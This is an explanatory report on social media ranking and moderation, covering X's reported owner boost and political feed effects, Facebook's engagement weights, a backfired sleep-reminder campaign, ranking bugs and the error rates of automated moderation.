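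Musk called Platformer's article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to Fortune (2023). Yet he had joked publicly about his tweets flooding the feed and had asked users to wait while the company adjusted its algorithm. Graham's numbers came from Twitter's own counters, which Platformer notes there are reasons to doubt. The increase could also reflect ordinary curiosity about Musk, who was in the news. But the numbers jumped suddenly at the reported time, as they would after an override, and Graham's evidence did not depend on the insiders' account. Only the insiders and their documents support the exact factor of 1,000. Platformer reported a day later that the boost remained in place at a lower value.

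The same episode shows that engineers can override a ranking without fully understanding it. Before they built the multiplier, they spent the night investigating why Musk's reach had dropped. One possibility was that many users had blocked or muted him. Some internal estimates suggested that his tweets also appeared only about half as often as they should have. A week earlier, Musk had fired an engineer who told him that people were losing interest. Platformer describes no settled diagnosis, but the engineers could still give Musk the result he wanted without knowing whether the system had a fault.

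### What X's published code shows about overrides

X's code releases let outsiders check for such interventions, at least partly. The code released in 2023 openly boosted accounts with a blue checkmark, which users can buy through a subscription. It multiplied these accounts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that by September 2025 these boosts had disappeared from the code or were in parts that no longer ran.

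Payment may still affect the ranking in a less visible way. The model that predicts engagement receives each author's checkmark status as an input, and X has not released the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much a checkmark raises a score. In the released code, push notifications still use an older service that by default places posts by accounts with the blue checkmark first. The settings also include multipliers for creators' posts. Their default of 1 leaves a score unchanged, but X can set them anywhere from 0 to 100. Because X sets the actual values outside the released code, it could change one without leaving a trace there.

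Bekavac and Mayer's inventory lists no multiplier reserved for a single named account, but for the same reason, this does not rule one out. The inventory also lists a table of "evergreen" posts that qualify for extra routes into people's feeds, with no explanation of who or what selects the posts. The newest of these routes were switched off by default.

PPC Land reported that Musk promised in January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, with monthly updates. X says it has removed hand-made features from its prediction model, but it can still override the model by adjusting the scores afterwards. The code published in August 2026 does this with a boost for new authors, so X still promotes some kinds of account by rule. Only the production settings could show whether it also promotes particular people.

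### X's ranked feed and its users' opinions

An override shows what the operator wants, but a feed can also change direction without anyone asking for it. The best evidence of this comes from an experiment on X, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). X offers a "For you" tab, which ranks posts by algorithm, and a "Following" tab, which lists posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Because X offers both, the researchers could run the study without its cooperation.

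In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited active users in the United States through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 3,759 had previously used the ranked feed and 1,206 the chronological one. Within each of these groups, the researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed. About 85% of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

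Several hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. A language model then sorted the posts by type and political leaning, and people checked samples of its work. Ranked posts had far more likes, 13,212 on average against 2,781. The mix of posts differed as well:

| Share of posts in the feed | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
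| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Both feeds showed more liberal posts than conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But Gauthier and colleagues estimate that ranking raised the share of conservative posts by about 20% and the share of liberal posts by only 3%, after allowing for differences between users. The difference for liberal posts is only barely statistically significant, while the others in the table are very unlikely to be due to chance.

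After switching to the ranked feed, users were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.8 to 10.2 points. Those who switched were also 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime (0.7 to 8.7), and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0).

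The lower ends of these ranges are close to zero, so the true shifts may be small. Asking many questions will turn up some differences by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21, which is modest but notable for seven weeks. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

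Leaving the ranked feed had no comparable effect. The group that switched it off differed from the group that kept it by about one percentage point on the Trump investigations, which could easily be chance, and the groups did not differ significantly on any other political measure. An earlier study by academics working with Meta had found the same on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Many readers took that study as a sign that ranking does not affect political views.

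Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed came across conservative activists and began to follow some of them. On the "Following" tab, these users would have seen a share of posts by conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than people who had never left that tab. Longtime users of the ranked feed had presumably built up such a list already, and when they switched to chronological order, they kept following the same accounts and seeing their posts. An operator that turns off the ranking therefore does not return users to where they would have been without it.

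The experiment supports this account but doesn't prove it. The two results come from different people, since no participant had the ranking switched on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed themselves were older and more often college-educated. The difference between the results persisted when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who change a default setting may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't capture, and might react more strongly to the same posts.

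### Why the experiment does not show intent

These results cannot show that Musk used X to move Americans to the right, because the study compared X's ranking with chronological order. A ranking that someone had tilted on purpose could produce the same feed as one that simply promoted whatever draws likes. Gauthier and colleagues write that effects like these depend on the owner's preferences, but their experiment did not vary the owner or his instructions.

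The timing gives some support to the innocent explanation. Before Musk bought the company, Twitter's own researchers had found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The experiment also ended about ten months before he publicly endorsed Trump. Neither fact rules out a deliberate change after the purchase. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter before it became X, mentions a later audit in which researchers ran 120 test accounts during the 2024 presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most from posts that X showed to people who did not follow them, a result to be expected under either explanation.

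X's published code does not settle whether any political tilt in its feed is intentional. Bekavac and Mayer found that the September 2025 version can label each post by political leaning, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no released filter or ranking step that relies on it. When X turns logging on, the system also counts how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it has shown each user. X can therefore notice a tilt in its feed if anyone there checks the counts. Evidence of intent would have to come from instructions, internal documents or the settings X actually used, like the material behind Platformer's report on the Musk boost.

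### From moving posts to moving people

Companies can make a whole category of posts much less visible across a platform, and they can raise one account above all others within a day. Evidence from outside the companies supports both claims. This does not show that a company can choose a social outcome and produce it. Talaga and colleagues could not determine whether less news on Facebook changed what people knew or believed. Opinions did shift on X, but nobody has shown that the company chose or expected the shift.

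The nearest thing to a counterexample is an experiment run outside the companies and cited by Gauthier and colleagues. Researchers used a browser extension to reorder posts in X's ranked feed. By moving posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down, they changed users' affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. A targeted change in ranking can therefore affect feelings that switching between X's two feeds did not change. The researchers had chosen the posts with that outcome in mind and surveyed users to measure it. A company that checked only whether the posts had moved would not learn how the change affected users.

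## Why changes to a feed have effects its engineers did not foresee

A company can usually predict which posts a change to its ranking will move up or down, but it is much harder to predict how people will respond. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms. He accepts that this is debatable, and his main evidence comes from one company, Facebook.

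### Why engineers might have so little control

Narayanan starts from the idea that a platform is a complex system. Its parts react to one another, so even someone who understands each part may fail to predict how the whole system will behave. His example is road traffic, where a new road can slow everybody down.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. One route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The town then builds a short link that lets drivers use both narrow roads. Everyone takes it, and the trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by going back to a wide road, because that would take 85 minutes. A planner who expected drivers to keep to their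 old routes would not have foreseen that the link could slow them down.

Users, creators and ranking software also react to one another, and engineers have few settings with which to steer them. Narayanan attributes the shortage of settings to the beliefs that a ranking should be neutral towards all posts except those that break the rules or come close, and that the algorithm knows best. He imagines that an engineer, asked to show more work-related posts during office hours, might reply that the software would already have learned to do this if users wanted it. He infers these beliefs from the design of Facebook's ranking, leaked internal discussions and opinions common among technologists. If he is right, the shortage is partly the companies' own choice, and they could add more settings.

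Single posts are especially hard to predict. Narayanan cites a 2016 study whose best model explained at most half of the variation in how often people retweeted a tweet, and did hardly better than a model that ignored what the tweet said. But luck with single posts largely averages out over millions of posts. Facebook could not have known which news posts would do badly after 2021, yet it made news as a whole much less visible. The unpredictability of single posts is therefore weak support for Narayanan's claim, and changes to a whole feed are a better test of it.

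### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less, and they had been writing fewer original posts for years. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the company's response, using internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. Facebook teams studied the decline but, as a data scientist there later wrote, "never really figured out" its cause. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to worse well-being. The documents show that the company also wanted to reverse the decline in engagement. It had drawn up the plan only in December 2017, according to a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA.

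Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for 5, and a significant comment or reshare for 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to Narayanan, Facebook cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight of a comment high. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that the weight of emoji reactions also fell to 1.5 that year.

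Three invented posts show what such a change does: a cousin's baby photo, a false rumour about food poisoning at a local restaurant, and a post asking whether dog owners are selfish. The percentages are the predicted chances that one user will take each action. The example assumes that users add text to their reshares, the weight of a comment stays at 30, and no multipliers apply.

| Post | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score, 2018 weights | Score, 2020 weights |
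|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo | 20% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Food rumour | 5% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Dog owners | 3% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Under the 2018 weights, the rumour comes first, and reshares contribute 30 × 0.02 = 0.60 of its 0.80 points. Under the 2020 weights, it drops to last place, as the engineers wanted. But the post about dog owners now comes first, even though its score has fallen slightly, because the rumour's score has fallen much further. The order would be the same if the weight of a comment were 15. If Facebook multiplied the photo's score by 1.5 because the cousin is a relative, the score would rise from 0.44 to 0.66 and the photo would come first.

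Facebook's own staff documented much of the harm from the 2018 weights. According to Hagey and Horwitz, company researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content unusually common among reshares. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its posts to 80% because of the new ranking, and parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their tone.

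Facebook's tests are better evidence that the formula contributed. The formula ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. When engineers reduced this boost for posts about civic matters and health, false content spread less. Facebook adopted this change in spring 2020.

The formula did not necessarily make whole societies more divided. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms existed. In Spain, the research firm Constella Intelligence counted 43% more insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and social issues in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence. The clashes themselves, rather than the formula, could explain that increase.

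The evidence that the 2020 repair also backfired is much weaker. Narayanan reasons that divisive posts provoke comments, and that posts that provoked comments must have gained once comments counted for far more than anything else. In connection with Fox News, he quotes a former social media producer who said the team had posted divisive material on purpose to get comments. But he calls a second backfire only "quite possible" and says that nobody outside the company can be sure without more internal documents. The invented posts above show that his reasoning is sound for some combinations of numbers, but they can't show that it held for Facebook's real ones.

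### Effects that Facebook did foresee

The same documents also contain evidence against Narayanan's view, because the company largely got what it wanted on the measures it was watching. Zuckerberg had expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and they did. The company had warned publishers that they would probably lose traffic. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46% compared with the previous six months. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users.

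Employees also predicted some of the harm. When Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like in 2017, one employee warned that feeds might fill with more controversial posts than agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to headlines that focus on anger, because the higher weight applied to all the new emojis, including "love" and "haha". Facebook later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and misinformation fell as intended, according to Nieman Lab (2021).

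High engagement scores could also make the company's demotions ineffective, as Nieman Lab reports. If a post scores 1,000 and everything else in the feed scores below 100, halving its score to 500 still leaves it at the top of the feed. An engineer who checked only that the demotion had been applied would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

"Very little control" is too strong for some effects. Facebook's engineers could predict fairly well how users as a group would respond to new weights over a few months, but they did much worse at predicting how publishers and parties would change what they posted. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how its change might backfire. But the warning about reactions shows that at least some of the harm was not unforeseen, because an employee predicted it and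 a manager accepted it.

### A reminder to go to sleep

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to reduce late-night use, but the campaign increased it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign, which the platform ran as a randomised experiment, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if speaking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a fixed bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The other 90% kept the usual ranking.

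The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and ended for each user once a reminder had appeared. The platform serves the average user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign changed very little of what anyone saw. The study covered 200,000 users, 100,000 from each group, who had all used the app on the first day. A reminder reached 18.48% of the treated group and 2.26% of the control group.

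During the campaign, the treated group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more in total. These figures are averages for everyone assigned to the treatment, including the four-fifths who never saw a reminder. To estimate the effect on people who saw one because of the campaign, the researchers divided the difference in use by the difference in exposure, which was 16.22 percentage points. For late-night use, this gives 0.0574 / 0.1622 = 0.354 in the study's standardised units, an increase of 92.85% compared with an average of 0.381. For total use, the increase is 13.51%.

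The reminders probably raised these people's late-night use by a smaller proportion than the near doubling implied by the average of 0.381. That average includes the third of the sample who never opened the app at night that week. People who saw a reminder were mostly awake and using the app at those hours, so their normal late-night use was probably well above average.

Several checks support the finding that the campaign caused the increase. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the two groups spent about the same total time on it. The campaign also didn't change how much people watched live streams, which the altered ranking did not cover. Among people who had stayed off the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the treated group than in the control group. That difference could easily be chance, but the reminders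 may have worked as intended on some of these people.

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the recommender learned from the campaign. They think it had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and had rarely shown them any, so it had collected little data that could correct the estimate. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they watched, and the system trained on the result. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

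They also built a simple mathematical model of it. Let θ be a user's true taste for celebrity videos, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m₀ the system's current estimate of it. New data move the estimate to

m = (1 − ω)·m₀ + ω·θ,

where ω is higher the more informative the data are. Updating a recommender has costs, so in the model the feed changes only if m differs from m₀ by more than some threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true taste is 0.6, the estimate 0.3 and the threshold 0.1. Ordinary use is not very informative. With ω = 0.2 the estimate moves to 0.36, which is too small a change to matter, and the mistake persists. The response to a reminder is more informative. With ω = 0.6 the estimate moves to 0.48, and the system starts to show more celebrity videos and continues after the bonus has ended. Real recommenders have no single threshold of this kind, and the researchers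 offer it only as a simplification.

The effect outlasted the campaign. In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher in the week after and 3.6% higher in the eighth week after. The study ends there, so it is unknown when late-night use returned to normal. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then became statistically indistinguishable from the control group's.

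The treated group's feeds also changed. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was about 4% larger than in the control group, and books' share was about 2% smaller. Kinds of video that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain the most. This fits the retraining explanation, but the researchers inferred the retraining, since they saw only what the recommender showed and not how it trained.

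The researchers considered other explanations. If the reminders had worked through novelty, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. A more serious alternative is that they worked as advertising, because a celebrity's face might make people want more celebrity videos and similar entertainment. If so, the rate at which people watched recommended videos should have risen most for videos related to celebrities. The researchers found that it rose for almost every kind of video, with no clear link to celebrities, which is evidence against this explanation. They could not fully rule out that the clips made people fonder of the app in general, though the lack of any effect on live streams makes this less likely.

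People may watch different things at 3 a.m. than at noon, and the figures for each kind of video cover the whole day. More late-night viewing could therefore have changed the mix of recommendations even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone's tastes. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help to separate the two explanations.

The random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign raised late-night use, and that some of the increase lasted for weeks. The cause is less certain. Whatever it was, the company chose which videos to promote, and the promotion had the opposite effect to the one the company said it intended. The company could see this only because it had kept most of its users out of the campaign. An ordinary one-week test would have shown use rising, but not that the increase would outlast the campaign by eight weeks or more.

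### What A/B tests miss

A/B tests work well for detecting effects that appear quickly and are limited to the users who receive the change. If a new ranking makes a feed dull, or leaves people feeling worse after two hours of scrolling, fewer of them will open the app over the next few days, and engineers will notice. Engineers will usually miss an effect that takes six months to appear, because few tests run that long.

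Companies run long tests for a few important decisions. Narayanan gives the example of Facebook's notifications, where sending more raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. A team that stopped the test after a month would have counted the change as a success and adopted it. But engineers cannot test every change for a year, so they have to guess in advance which ones will have slow effects.

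A test also goes wrong when one user's treatment affects another user. Suppose everyone sees 100 angry posts a month, all reshared by friends. A new ranking would make people reshare more, raising the number to 120 if everyone had it. Engineers give the new ranking to a random half of users. About half of each person's friends then have it, so people in both groups see about 110 angry posts. The test shows no effect, but after the launch everyone sees 120.

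The sleep-reminder experiment had a milder form of this problem, because the same recommender served and learned from both groups. If it showed the control group more celebrity videos because the treated group had watched them, the comparison understates the effect. Luo and colleagues expect this bias to be small, since only a tenth of users were in the treated group and a recommender relies mainly on each user's own history.

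Testing a new ranking on a small share of users can't show how creators will respond once everyone has it. Facebook says it tested various versions of its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) ranking before launching it, according to KVIA, but a test on a few users gives a political party no reason to change its posts. For example, a party's attack posts might reach 40% more people than its friendly ones under the new ranking and 10% fewer under the old one. If 5% of the party's audience has the new ranking, switching to attacks changes its reach by 0.05 × 40 − 0.95 × 10 = −7.5%, so the party stays friendly. After the launch, the same switch gains 40%. These figures are invented, but parties in Poland and Spain told Facebook's researchers about this kind of switch after the launch.

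Harm to a whole society affects both groups in a test alike, and Narayanan calls it "impossible even in theory" to measure by experimenting on individual users. A company could try a new ranking in some countries and not in others. Facebook gave posts less credit for chains of reshares in a few places, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, before it did so more widely. But there are few countries to compare, they differ in many ways, and a war or an election in one can easily hide the effect of a new ranking.

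Engineers cannot assume that removing a feature will reverse the effect of adding it. On X, switching to the ranked feed shifted some political opinions, but switching away from it did not shift them back.

These gaps support a narrower version of Narayanan's claim. Engineers can foresee an effect if they have thought to measure it and it appears before a test ends. They have much less control over the slow and collective effects that platforms' critics care about most, and predicting clicks better won't help much with those.

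### When Facebook's demotions failed

Facebook's weights and the sleep campaign both worked as designed. A feed can also surprise its engineers because the software is broken, and then the company's control depends on how quickly it finds the fault. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed should have demoted accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims, but those accounts' views rose by up to 30%.

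The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) is based on an internal report. The engineers couldn't find the cause of the surge, which subsided after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The system also failed to demote posts that probably contained nudity or violence, and posts from Russian state media, which Facebook had promised to stop recommending after Russia invaded Ukraine. The company ranked the incident in its second most serious category, below emergencies such as a worldwide outage.

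The internal report called the incident a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that up to half of News Feed views had carried some risk, meaning that they took place in feeds where a demotion might have failed. The estimate doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

Meta confirmed the incident but described it as minor. Its spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal measures. He blamed a software bug, which he said had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's measures and did not affect posts that qualified for deletion. Both versions can be true. If the repeat offenders normally received 1% of all views (an invented figure), a 30% rise would add only 0.3% to the total. But a feed-wide average is a poor measure of a fault that mainly helps the accounts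 a company is trying to restrain.

Neither Meta nor the internal report, as The Verge described it, explained why the search took five months, but two details suggest reasons. The surges came and went, so engineers often had no active fault to examine, and a quiet week could look like a successful repair. Internal documents also dated the bug to 2019, two years before it had any noticeable effect. Engineers usually investigate a new problem by checking recent changes first, and the faulty code was already old. Something must have activated it in October 2021, but Meta has not said what.

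Outsiders learned of the fault only because someone leaked the report, nearly three weeks after the repair. The headline of Carpenter (2022), *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, goes further than the evidence. The engineers noticed the surge, kept looking and eventually fixed the fault, so they could detect and repair at least some faults, though slowly. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, considered bugs inevitable in a system of that size and was more worried that the public would normally never hear of them.

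### Violent videos on Instagram

A similar but much more noticeable fault in February 2025 filled Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, with footage of people being beaten, shot or killed. It affected users around the world. Most reports say it began on 26 February, though Duffy, in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, dates the first complaints to a day earlier. On 27 February, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that made Instagram recommend videos it should not have. It did not explain what caused the error, according to CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*. Instagram also declined to say how many people were affected, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025), although some of the videos had millions of views.

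According to the reports, many of the videos carried Instagram's "sensitive content" label, so its classifiers had apparently recognised them. Users also complained that they saw the videos even with the app's sensitive content filter at its strictest setting. The failure was therefore probably in the step that should have kept labelled videos out of people's recommendations.

One uploader's experience fits this explanation. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 Instagram pages of graphic content, told CBS News that some of his months-old posts suddenly went viral that day, and estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers. He concluded that Instagram had changed its algorithm, but he also said that such videos always hold viewers' attention best. If they do, a filter that stopped working for a day would be enough to produce the flood, because the ranking would place the gore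 near the top without any change to its weights, though only Meta could confirm that this happened.

Meta ended the flood of violent posts within about two days, but took five months to end the demotion fault of 2021. The difference may be due as much to the kind of fault as to the company's skill. Users send thousands of complaints within hours when their feeds fill with killings, but they have no way to know that anything is wrong when they see a few more misleading posts than usual.

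Instagram also continued to recommend a good deal of violence after the repair. Between February and April 2025, CBS News identified more than 600 Instagram accounts posting short videos of real violence. Instagram's "suggested for you" feature recommended more than 300 accounts whose posts the company had already flagged as sensitive. Users told the reporters that the app had shown them unwanted gore both before and after the incident. Meta replied that its policy is not to recommend violent content.

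## How often automated moderation is wrong, and why

A moderation system can work exactly as its engineers built it and still remove thousands of posts that broke no rule. This happens largely because rule-breaking posts are rare, so even a classifier that seldom flags permitted posts can flag more of them than rule-breaking ones.

### Why rare violations lead to many false positives

Suppose users publish 10 million posts in a day, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break a rule against violence. A classifier that catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 will flag 9,000 posts that break the rule and 99,900 that don't. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that actually break the rule, is 9,000 / 108,900, or about 8%.

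If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent posts and still caught 90% of the rule-breaking ones, it would flag 999 innocent posts, and its precision would be 90%. That would require a better classifier. With the current one, engineers can reduce wrongful flags only by raising the threshold for action, which also lets more rule-breaking posts through. The catch rates at the two higher thresholds below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

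| Threshold | Guilty posts caught | Guilty posts missed | Innocent posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Middle | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,990 | 41% |
| High | 4,000 | 6,000 | 999 | 80% |

Raising the threshold from low to middle spares about 90,000 acceptable posts but misses 2,000 more violating ones, or one for every 45 spared. Raising it to high spares another 9,000 but misses 3,000 more, or one for every three. An operator might accept the low threshold for videos of child abuse, where each miss does terrible harm, and the high one for insults. The operator can choose any threshold in the table, but none has both the catch rate of the lowest and the precision of the highest.

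Human review helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose reviewers check all 108,900 posts the classifier flags each day at the low threshold, and judge 95% of them correctly. They will remove 8,550 posts that break the rules and 4,995 that don't, so more than a third of the removals are still wrong.

The same classifier does much better on a common offence. If 10% of the posts were spam, it would correctly flag 900,000 spam posts and wrongly flag 90,000 others, a precision of 91%. Average precision across a platform can therefore be high because of spam, even if most removals for a rarer offence are wrong. Spam made up 84.5% of the 894 million comments that YouTube removed between July and September 2023, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

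"Accuracy" can be even more misleading. If it means the share of all posts that the software judges correctly, the classifier at the low threshold is 99% accurate, because it correctly leaves nearly all innocent posts alone. Even software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

### Why some posts are hard to judge

Classifiers tend to make more errors when a post's meaning depends on information outside the post. Footage of a stabbing may come from a news report, a feature film or a threat. "What a genius" may be praise or mockery, depending on the post it answers. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), algorithms cannot always distinguish terrorist propaganda from human rights footage, or hate speech from provocative comedy. Google relies on human reviewers for such cases.

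Sometimes the facts needed to judge a post aren't online. In the first half of 2025, Google received 935,387 legal notices from the EU about content on Google Maps, nearly all alleging defamation. It processed about two-thirds of them without human involvement. If a review accuses a restaurant of serving spoiled fish, whether it is defamatory may depend on whether the fish was spoiled, and neither software nor a human moderator can tell that from the text.

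Accuracy also varies by language. Google tested its automated moderation of reviews, photos and other contributions to Maps in 26 European languages. The system was right 94% of the time in Greek and Norwegian but only 72% of the time in Maltese. The margins of error for Greek (88% to 97%) and Maltese (64% to 79%) do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Irish (76%) and Icelandic (80%) had the next lowest accuracy. All three languages have few speakers, so the software probably has fewer examples to learn from.

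These tests treat a human reviewer's judgment as the correct answer, but reviewers apply rules inconsistently. Late in 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that were of nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the sample. If that is right, these changes alone raised the estimate by about half.

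Small inconsistencies in reviewers' decisions matter most where violations are rare. YouTube's Violative View Rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos it should have removed, was 0.14% to 0.15% in the second quarter of 2025. If reviewers wrongly marked one in every thousand sampled videos as a violation, that alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the rate. The rate also depends on what the rules forbid, and it rose slightly after YouTube tightened its online gambling policy early that year.

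Other errors come from people who try to evade detection. Someone who crops a banned clip may change its digital fingerprint enough to avoid a match. Scammers reword an advertisement once the old wording stops working, so a classifier trained on earlier scams misses the new ones. Engineers can flag anything roughly similar, but this also catches more honest sellers. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them and the remaining nearly 13 million only after a report.

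### What platforms publish about their errors

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a European Union law, requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The largest platforms must report twice a year. The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* reports that in this format, platforms must also give the share of decisions made fully or partly by software.

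TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, including videos, comments and advertisements. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review. TikTok later confirmed that 97.6% of these automated decisions were accurate. If that rate holds for all of them, about 2.5 million were wrong.

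Six months earlier, TikTok (2025) had reported 27.8 million removals and an accuracy of 99.2%. The later total included comments for the first time, so the difference doesn't show that its software got worse.

Meta publishes precision, the measure that most directly shows how many removals are wrong, for the whole world and not just the EU. At the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Google uses a different measure for almost every service.

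| Service | Period | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | First half of 2026 | About 91% | Share of removals that were correct |
| Instagram | First half of 2026 | About 92% | Share of removals that were correct |
| TikTok | Second half of 2025 | 97.6% | Share of automated decisions that TikTok later confirmed |
| Google Maps | First half of 2025 | 88% | Share of automated decisions that agree with a human check of a random sample |
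| Google advertisements | First half of 2025 | 0.17% | Automated decisions that people reversed on later review |
| Google Shopping | First half of 2025 | Under 0.05% | Automated actions that Google reversed after an appeal |
| YouTube | Second quarter of 2025 | 0.14–0.15% | Share of views that went to videos YouTube should have removed |

The table can't be used to rank the services because the errors were measured differently. Google Maps looks far worse than Google Shopping, but its figure comes from checking a random sample for errors, including those nobody complained about. The Shopping figure includes an error only if a seller appealed and won.

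YouTube's Violative View Rate does not count videos removed by mistake. The rate might even improve if YouTube removed every video that contained a knife. YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, according to Google's *Transparency Center*, and the rate does not show how many of them had broken no rule.

The problem looks much larger when measured by appeals. Sellers appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated actions, but Google reversed 71% of those whose appeals it closed in the same period. The apparent error rate is therefore 0.05% of all automated actions, or 71% of those with closed appeals. The lower figure leaves out mistakes that sellers did not appeal, while the higher one covers only sellers who thought an appeal was worth the trouble, and they were probably right more often than the rest.

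The same caution applies to totals for the whole EU. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users brought to the centre, an independent body, between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, and it overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed. Users chose which decisions to dispute, so these figures don't show that platforms get half of all removals wrong.

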